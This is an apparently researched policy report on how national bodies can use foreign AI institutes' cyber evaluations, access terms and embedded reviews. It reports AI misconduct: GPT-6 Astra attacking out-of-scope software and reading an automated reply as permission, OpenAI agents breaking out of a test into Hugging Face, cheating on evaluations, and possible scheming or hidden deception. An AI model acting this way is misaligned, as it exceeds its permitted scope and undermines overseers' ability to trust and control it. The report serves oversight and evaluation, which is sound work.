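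The objection is strongest against reviews that end in a single verdict. "METR agrees that the risk is low" is accurate about the May review but leaves out nearly everything useful in it. A national body that reads a developer's documents and announces that it has no major concerns would give the developer a free endorsement. It can avoid this by judging each claim separately as supported, unsupported or unchecked. It should also publish what it asked for and didn't receive, and refuse any agreement that lets the developer approve its conclusions. Some developers will share less on those terms, so the body may have to accept a shallower review to stay free to publish it.

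## When can a body rely on a foreign institute's findings?

A national body can use a foreign institute's result without repeating the test if it knows what the institute tested, under what conditions, and who set the terms. Usually it knows only part of this. The institute chose its tests for its own government, so even a careful and honest report may not cover what a reader in another country needs to know.

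### What a reader has to know

Before using a foreign result, a reader should look for:

- the version of the model and its date
- whether the safeguards were on, off or reduced
- the elicitation, including how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the model could use
- the tasks, and whether they have changed since the institute's last report
- the number of runs
- the terms of access, including what the developer could refuse to supply
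- who could edit the report before publication

The institutes largely agree that evaluators should disclose the details of their tests. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from the institutes' international network, was published in July 2026. It asks evaluators to record the model version, the settings and the state of the safeguards, and to keep complete logs. It also asks them to name the provider whose servers ran the model, because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A body that reads an evaluation of an open-weight model and then rents the model from a cheaper provider may be testing a less capable version.

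The terms of access and any right to edit the report are part of the institute's relationship with the developer. Canada's AI safety institute recommends disclosing that relationship as a possible conflict of interest in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department, ISED. It also suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. INESIA belongs to the network, so it can reasonably ask a fellow member for details that the public report leaves out, though the Canadian advice doesn't oblige the member to provide them.

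Leaving out one of these details can reverse a comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a later comparison in which Mythos scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. Someone who compared GPT-5.5's score with the April figure would rank Mythos higher, the reverse of the later result. A change in the tasks, the budget or the number of runs could explain why the two Mythos scores differ, even if the model stayed the same.

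### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

The British tests of Mythos mattered a great deal to other governments because Anthropic had made dramatic claims about its own model and few outsiders could check them. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

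AISI's main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

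TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that GPT-5.5 has since completed the same attack in 2 of 10 runs, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 1 of 10. The intervals below use the exact binomial method, which suits small samples.

| Model | Completed runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
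| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

All five intervals overlap. The runs alone don't establish that Mythos improved, even though its success rate appears to have doubled in a month, from three completed runs in ten to six in ten. If the two versions were equally good, chance would divide the nine completed runs at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

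The newer version may still be better. It also finished 3 of 10 runs on "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, which the April version had failed to complete. If the April version also had ten attempts, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.21. Two results in the same direction are better evidence than either alone, but they are not conclusive. A foreign reader could learn more by asking AISI how many steps each run completed, since the table counts a run as a failure whether it stopped at step 5 or step 31. The reader should also ask how AISI scored cheating, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

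The April result shows that Mythos Preview could carry out the complete attack under the test conditions. More failed runs would lower the estimated success rate but wouldn't change that finding. The exact rate also matters less if an attacker can try again. Even at a success rate of about 7%, the bottom of the April interval, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

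AISI concluded that, once it had access to the network, the model could on its own attack at least small company systems that were weakly defended and vulnerable. AISI didn't extend this conclusion to well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders and didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. However, the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so it would probably have scored higher with a larger limit.

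A foreign body can generally rely on a model's success in a test more than on its failure. In April, a German agency could have used the British finding to warn small companies straight away. It couldn't have concluded from the model's failure on Cooling Tower that German power stations were safe, and AISI didn't claim that they were. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the simulated network, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later, the newer version completed the range.

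### The model AISI tested and the product on sale

In September 2026 AISI published tests, run in a simulation, of whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the permitted scope of a security exercise. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI used a pre-release version and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.

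The 29.2% figure indicates what Astra's underlying model tends to do with the filters off. It doesn't estimate how often a customer's copy would attack someone, because a company in Lyon that buys access gets the released version with the filters on. The figure matters if the filters fail or if OpenAI's own staff run the model without them. The second case is plausible, since in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of one of its internal cyber tests and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A government worried about what happens inside OpenAI would want the figure with the filters off, while one deciding whether its ministries should buy Astra would need the figure with them on.

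Developers let AISI disable their filters for its cyber tests because they trust it as a testing partner. AISI acknowledges that these conditions do not reflect how the public gets the models. A European body without that access could run comparable tests on the public product through an ordinary paid account. Comparing its results with AISI's would show how much protection the filters provide.

OpenAI's own test ranks the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI built it after the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did so in 0% of cases and Sol, running without production safeguards, in 48%. The company calls Astra its most aligned model. A reader who saw only one of the two tests would think that Astra had either fixed Sol's problem (OpenAI's test) or made it much worse (AISI's).

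Both results may be accurate, because the tasks and instructions differed, and the model versions may have differed too. AISI rewrote its instructions to specify that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks outside them. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A company whose staff answered "no" might see fewer attacks, although how many fewer can't be estimated from AISI's figures. The most useful next step would be for AISI and OpenAI to run each other's tests on the same version of the model.

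AISI considers the main limitation of its results that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's 0% result.

The percentages are also hard to interpret without the number of runs. For example, 29.2% and 6.3% could come from 7 attacks in 24 runs and 1 attack in 16. Fisher's test would then give a p-value of about 0.11, and chance would be a plausible explanation for the difference. The same percentages could also come from 14 attacks in 48 runs and 3 attacks in 48, which would give a p-value of about 0.006. A body that wants to cite the comparison should get the counts from AISI first.

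OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Because these tests concern users who try to misuse the model, they don't show whether Astra would go beyond its instructions during a legitimate task, which is what AISI studied.

### A clear result with a faulty set-up

AISI's December 2026 tests had the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the Mythos comparison. The new range, "Zero Energy", simulates a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 out of 11, excluding one cut short by an infrastructure problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The exact 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's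 success rate starts at about 72%. The gap between the Astra models and Sol is far too wide to be due to chance.

However, AISI had misconfigured a router, so the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended. More runs with the same router would have repeated the mistake. AISI disclosed the error, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's other caveats. The safeguards were disabled, neither people nor AI responded to the attack, one of Windows' security features was off, and the network lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

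OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product came with stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI's reply is a fair point about misuse by customers, but it doesn't dispute AISI's finding about what the model can do.

A second evaluator's results suggest that findings depend heavily on the tasks. Irregular, a private testing company, gave GPT-6 Astra objectives to achieve against real, current software and hardware, again with no planted weakness. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones. Someone who had read only about 11 completed runs out of 11 would probably have expected higher success rates. A body that can find two independent tests of the same ability should read both before deciding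 whether to run a third.

### What the institutes have tested and agreed together

Institutes can find out how far their results are interchangeable by testing the same model. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share model access and research. Later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both before release. The wider network then tested AI agents in an exercise published in July 2025, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. AISI says the exercise was meant to advance the methods for testing agents, so it bears more on how institutes should test than on whether a particular model is safe.

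In an exercise like this, a disagreement can be more useful than matching scores if the institutes trace its cause. Suppose the Paris institute reports that a model completed 40% of the tasks and the London institute reports 60%. Each could then grade the other's transcripts. If both graders give the Paris transcripts 40% and the London transcripts 60%, the difference arose when the institutes ran the model, perhaps because their prompts or tools differed. If the Paris grader gives both sets 40% and the London grader gives both 60%, the difference lies in the grading. In its guidance, NAAIMES says that scoring should always be comparable, but that prompts may have to differ between models, because a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about what that model can do.

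In February 2026 the network published a statement on testing, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agree on eight points:

- Evaluators should set their objectives before the test.
- They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- The elicitation should suit the purpose, which may be to find the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
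- Evaluators should check quality, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
- Each evaluation should have its own description in the report.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should include estimates of uncertainty and should hold outside the test.
- Tests should consider different languages and cultures.

These points are sensible, and few evaluators would object to them. The five questions the members left open matter more to a body deciding whether to rely on a foreign result: whether tests should start from a theory of how harm could occur, what evaluators should do first with limited resources, which details they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as models. The last question is the difficulty with Astra, because AISI tested the model without its filters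 and the customer buys a system that includes them.

Members have since written papers on three of the questions: Singapore on testing systems, Canada on disclosure, and INESIA on priorities. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA advises evaluators to start with the decision the test will inform and ask which results would change it. INESIA also recommends running light tests first to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The same advice works for choosing which foreign findings to replicate. If a ministry would ban a model from its networks whether the true success rate was 7% or 65%, INESIA would gain little by narrowing the interval.

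The network's July guidance is more specific than the February statement, but it covers only automated tests, which are mostly sets of questions with machine-graded answers. It excludes tests of agents, of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, as well as the interpretation of results. It therefore covers neither of the British findings that other governments most wanted to use, because the Mythos tests involved an agent and the September tests of Astra measured how the model tended to behave. AISI expects the network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents.

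### Chinese models and American interests

CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own account of the February agreement. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests in the network. Every institute works for a government, but few say so this plainly, and a foreign reader should keep CAISI's stated aims in mind when it compares American models with Chinese ones.

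CAISI has published several such comparisons. After testing DeepSeek V3.1, it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST reports that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and behind the leading American models. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested its successor, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, achieved a full exploit. Leading American models did so in 20 of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

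A critic could object that CAISI is charged with supporting American industry and keeps finding that American models are ahead. It chooses the tasks, the models for comparison and which finding comes first in the summary. CAISI can reply that others are free to check its findings. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, so a French or Spanish institute can run the model itself without permission from the American or Chinese government, though few findings about American models can be checked this way.

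AISI's separate work also supports the general direction of the result. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Britain is not neutral between the United States and China, and its institute depends on American developers for access, but on this evidence the Chinese models do trail and the gap has narrowed.

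National interest probably influences emphasis more than it influences the numbers. It is accurate to say both that Kimi K3 trails the American models by a wide margin and that a model anyone can download has completed a 32-step network attack. Kimi K3 completed that attack in 1 run out of 10, which is not significantly different from Mythos Preview's 3 out of 10 in April (Fisher's test, p is about 0.58), although Kimi K3 was clearly weaker on the exploit tasks. The first statement matters more to officials in Washington concerned with the American lead, but the second is more urgent for a European cybersecurity agency because Moonshot can't withdraw the weights or force anyone to keep filters on them. The agency should take the data from the joint assessment and write its own summary.

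CAISI also risks more by publishing harsh findings about American models than about Chinese ones. Its access to unreleased American models rests on voluntary agreements that the companies can leave at any time, according to The Next Web. It needs nothing from Moonshot once the weights are public, so it risks very little by publishing a harsh finding about Kimi K3. Politics can affect the institute too. The White House forced out its newly chosen director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration was in a dispute with. A foreign reader therefore has more reason to worry about what CAISI leaves unpublished on American models than about errors in its findings on Chinese ones.

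### What metrology institutes do differently

A factory in France can accept a calibration certificate from a laboratory in Brazil without repeating the measurements. This works because national metrology institutes, which maintain each country's measurement standards, have recognised each other's measurements under a common arrangement since 1999. LNE, the metrology member of INESIA, takes part in the arrangement.

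National measurement institutes all use the same definitions of the kilogram and the metre, and they can check their instruments against reference materials, such as a steel sample of known composition. In comparison rounds, each institute measures the same object, and the organisers publish how far the results differ. Experts from other institutes also review each laboratory's methods and quality system before its measurement capabilities go into a public database.

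Commercial laboratories have a similar arrangement. A national accreditation body checks a laboratory against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and accreditation bodies from other countries check the accreditation body. The laboratory also takes part in comparison rounds, so a customer abroad doesn't have to rely on its paperwork alone.

AI testing lacks much of this, starting with agreement on what the tests measure. NIST acknowledges that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurements are valid. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's effects in the real world, separates measurement, which assigns a number or category to some attribute, from evaluation, which interprets the result in context. Two institutes could agree that a model finished 3 of 10 runs and still disagree about how much danger this poses to a hospital.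 Under mutual recognition, a country could accept a foreign institute's count, but it would still have to judge the danger for itself.

The test results are also too imprecise for comparison rounds to reveal much. Laboratories often compare two results with the formula

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two results and U₁ and U₂ are their margins of error at roughly 95% confidence. A value above 1 suggests that at least one laboratory has made a mistake or understated its margin. Suppose one institute finds that a model completes 3 of 10 runs and another finds 6 of 10. The margins are about 28 and 30 percentage points, which makes E about 0.7. The two institutes would pass the comparison even though one reported twice the success rate of the other.

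To detect a ten-point gap, each institute would need up to about 190 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 190 runs would cost each institute about $32,000, before staff and equipment. At GPT-6 Astra's median of $429, they would cost about $82,000.

An open-weight model could serve as a shared reference, since every institute can download the same weights. The institutes would agree on the software and settings for running it, so that their scores were comparable, and each would test it alongside the new model. If the London and Paris institutes got the same score for the reference model but different scores for the new one, they would first check whether they had received the same version of the new model.

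The tests quickly become outdated. AISI had planned to use Zero Energy for several months, but the models solved it as soon as AISI tested them on it. Unlike a steel sample, which can remain useful for decades, a hacking range may stop distinguishing between the strongest models before ten institutes finish a comparison round. Publishing the tasks would make them easier to share but could shorten the time they remain useful.

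Peer audits may be the easiest part to copy. Under a confidentiality agreement, two experts from INESIA could spend a week at AISI reading transcripts, checking how the staff grade them and seeing which passages of a report the developer had asked to change. They would need consent from AISI and from the developers whose material they would see, but no new model access. AISI's experts could then do the same in Paris. The network's guidance covers what evaluators should record, but it doesn't provide for such audits.

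EU law recognises foreign testing only in a narrow area. Notified bodies check certain high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices, before they go on sale. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a conformity assessment body from outside the EU can do this work if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models for systemic risk, so even an Article 39 agreement with Britain or the United States would not give AISI's findings on Mythos or Astra legal force in the EU. European bodies can still use those findings as evidence, and Article 39 doesn't prevent INESIA from asking AISI for the run counts and transcripts behind them.

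## What access, staff and equipment does a review require?

To rerun a developer's tests or design new ones, a reviewer needs the model (often in a form that customers never get), people who know how to test it, a computing budget, and a network that keeps the model off the live internet. A government can pay for most of this, but access to an unreleased model depends on the developer and, as several episodes in 2026 showed, on the American government.

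### What each level of access lets a reviewer test

Anyone with a paid account can test a released model through its public interface. This is enough to check claims about the product, such as that it refuses to help with poisons or that its filters stop a known jailbreak. The security needs are modest, though the reviewer should securely store any prompts that get past the safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks: guardrails can hide what the model is capable of, request limits can leave the samples too small, and the tests come too late to influence the release.

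The developer can also supply a version of the model without safeguards, which hasn't been trained to refuse and has the classifiers that screen requests and answers switched off. The reviewer can then test claims about the model's capabilities and how much its safeguards contribute. Someone who stole the reviewer's login could use this version to plan an attack, so the body needs named users, accounts that expire automatically and a record of every request.

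A reviewer who can see the model's reasoning traces can tell whether the model refused a task, gave up or wasn't able to do it. The reviewer also needs the developer's own logs and transcripts to check claims about how the developer ran its tests. Developers can share very different amounts of this material. OpenAI once gave METR a bare statement that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results, so METR had nothing to recalculate. By contrast, Charnock and colleagues describe sharing full internal reports with transcripts. A transcript of a biology test may name specific pathogens, so the developer might remove those passages or show them only in a supervised reading room.

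A body that mainly reviews other organisations' tests should probably ask for transcripts before it asks for the model. With transcripts, it can reanalyse a developer's results without running the model, but it can't work out from the model alone what the developer did.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on data that the reviewer chooses. A model that refuses or fails a task may complete it after fine-tuning, so this gives a more reliable upper limit on its capabilities. Fine-tuning is especially useful for reviewing open-weight models, because criminals can fine-tune them too. The reviewer's training data and any methods for bypassing the safeguards could help an attacker, so they need the same protection as the model.

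Developers who allow fine-tuning may also share log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a one-word answer that reveals a dangerous fact. A reviewer who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that word (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). With full log-probabilities, the reviewer can see the word's probability after a single request. This works less well for long tasks, because the model can reach the same result in too many ways. Developers are wary of sharing log-probabilities because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and design.

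The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A reviewer with access to them can observe the model's internal states as it answers, alter those states, and look for patterns associated with lying. The reviewer can then test claims that a model has no hidden capabilities or isn't concealing its aims, although the methods are still new. Access to the weights also carries the greatest security risk, because a thief who copied them would have the model permanently.

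Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let the reviewer run the same experiments through a special interface as with a copy of the weights, or invite the reviewer to its offices. However, the developer has to build that interface and can watch what the reviewer does with it. Alliancy reports that Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, thinks evaluation will remain an unattainable ideal if developers refuse to share information such as the weights, which may be too pessimistic given these alternatives.

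Reviewers need access to internal models and staff to check claims about training, monitoring and the company's own use of its models. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough to assess scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Suppose a developer penalised a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentioned deceiving someone, and the finished model never mentions it. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may only have stopped writing about it. Earlier checkpoints and records of what the developer rewarded could help reviewers tell which happened. A developer can reasonably ask reviewers with this much access to undergo background checks, sign confidentiality agreements and work on its premises.

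The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to how much the model has changed. For a minor update, evaluators might only need to question the model and see its answers. A large jump in capability would justify access to fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and a step change would justify full access to the model's internals.

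The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025 the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Evaluators can find obvious weaknesses in that time, but they can rarely build new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. A longer period may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during that period, so the reviewer should rerun a few tests on the final version.

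Extra time can change a review's conclusions. In July 2025 a team from the US body CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought that an attacker couldn't exploit them. After more analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time.

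### Access delayed, cut off and restored

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, didn't get access to a Mythos model until September. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to have access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access. The talks then turned to how ENISA could guarantee "secure access" on the European side, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, according to Newman (2026), *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

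OpenAI moved much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The difference reflects more than each company's willingness to give access. OpenAI had already given ENISA an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, so this was not their first arrangement. Anthropic's five months are counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, but ENISA received a later model. The US government also barred foreigners from using that model for almost three weeks of the wait.

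That ban began on 12 June, when an emergency export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. The lawyers Corinne Thiérache and Amanda Rolin describe it in Alliancy's *Garder la main sur l'IA sans renoncer aux meilleurs modèles*. The US government cited national security and feared that users could get round the models' safeguards. A European body halfway through a month of testing would have had to stop, whatever Anthropic had promised.

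ENISA's access also has limits. It didn't include Mythos 5.1, the newest version at the time, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. In September, neither the Commission nor Anthropic would say which configuration ENISA was testing. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether a low score would be due to the model or its filters.

Even the British institute, AISI, which has tested more of these models than most, lost access for a time. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

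On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an American official described it as the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The US review may have come first, or officials may not have applied the policy to every model.

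In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name them all, and the White House's request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement didn't show that the request had been dropped. In December AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled. Testing the model this way requires OpenAI's cooperation, so OpenAI at least was sharing new models with the institute again. According to The Indian Express, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

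The EU can now compel developers to give some access, but no European law can lift an American export ban. A national body should therefore have its tests ready before it gets access to a model, run the most important ones first, and save complete logs as it goes. It would then have something to publish if access ended after three days. It should also ask the developer to keep the tested version available after newer ones come out, because otherwise nobody can replicate the results.

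### Embedded evaluation

The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, defines an embedded evaluation as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documentation for an extended period. It cites several proposals for this approach. GovAI, a British research organisation, has written a white paper, and Apollo Research has published a set of principles. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions in a public letter, calling for evaluators to have broad access, independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

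METR proposed in October 2026 that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally be able to use the company's code and infrastructure, including the training code, much as an employee studying similar questions would.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

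As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control in the negotiations, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. INESIA or the German institute could well count as new, and would then have to negotiate for the freedom that METR already has. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports.

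On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The terms are set out by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.
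- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The two plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI gives four firms some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is much more access than an ordinary evaluator gets, but less than an employee has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI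 follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit which findings it can publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These are decent protections, but without confirmation or independent evidence, readers would still not learn that the monitor was off.

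The AI Office will hold an online workshop on such questions in January 2027. It asks what qualifications embedded evaluators need and who should grade them, what they should have access to and for how long, and who settles disputes about the scope. It also asks when a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should indicate if the redactions affect its conclusions. The workshop may also cover cooling-off periods and the rotation of evaluators. INESIA's members have an interest in submitting a proposal, because the answers may influence what European evaluators can later ask for.

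### Depth of access and dependence on the developer

An evaluator who works inside a company for months learns things nobody could discover from outside, but also has more to lose by annoying the company. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A planned two-day visit grew to six days over three trips, and the researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access they eventually had and stood by their findings. But they admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

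I find no stronger evidence of the problem than this admission.

 Nobody had to threaten the researchers for the concern to affect what they wrote, and they deserve credit for disclosing it.

Money can also compromise a reviewer's independence. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many evaluators are small and can come to depend on the companies they assess. Some may own shares in a developer or hope to work there later. The paper cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A publicly funded national body does not rely on developers' fees, but it still depends on developers for access.

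The developer's staff may be under pressure too. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, which makes access to staff less useful.

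Some of the measures that developers want would also burden small bodies more. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time. The second measure would protect trade secrets, but a body with only four qualified people could cover very few developers at once.

Sportisse thinks that to give developers a reason to cooperate, evaluators need their own test benches and enough scientific and technological credibility for their results to interest developers. CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent support his view, because OpenAI learned about vulnerabilities that it could then fix. But AISI had plenty of tests and credibility, and it still didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 because of a political decision in Washington.

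A national body can check most claims without embedding staff at the developer. It can test a product's filters from outside and check scores against transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. Embedding makes most sense for claims about training and internal use, which the body can't check any other way. A body that also keeps testing from outside can still publish some results if the developer ends the embedded work, which weakens any threat to end it.

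### People, money and computing

AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Bloomberg. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026 with a team of 36, The Next Web reports. INESIA is not a separate legal entity, so its capacity depends on how many people its members assign to it. The total headcount of Inria or LNE would overstate that capacity, because much of their work is unrelated to general-purpose models.

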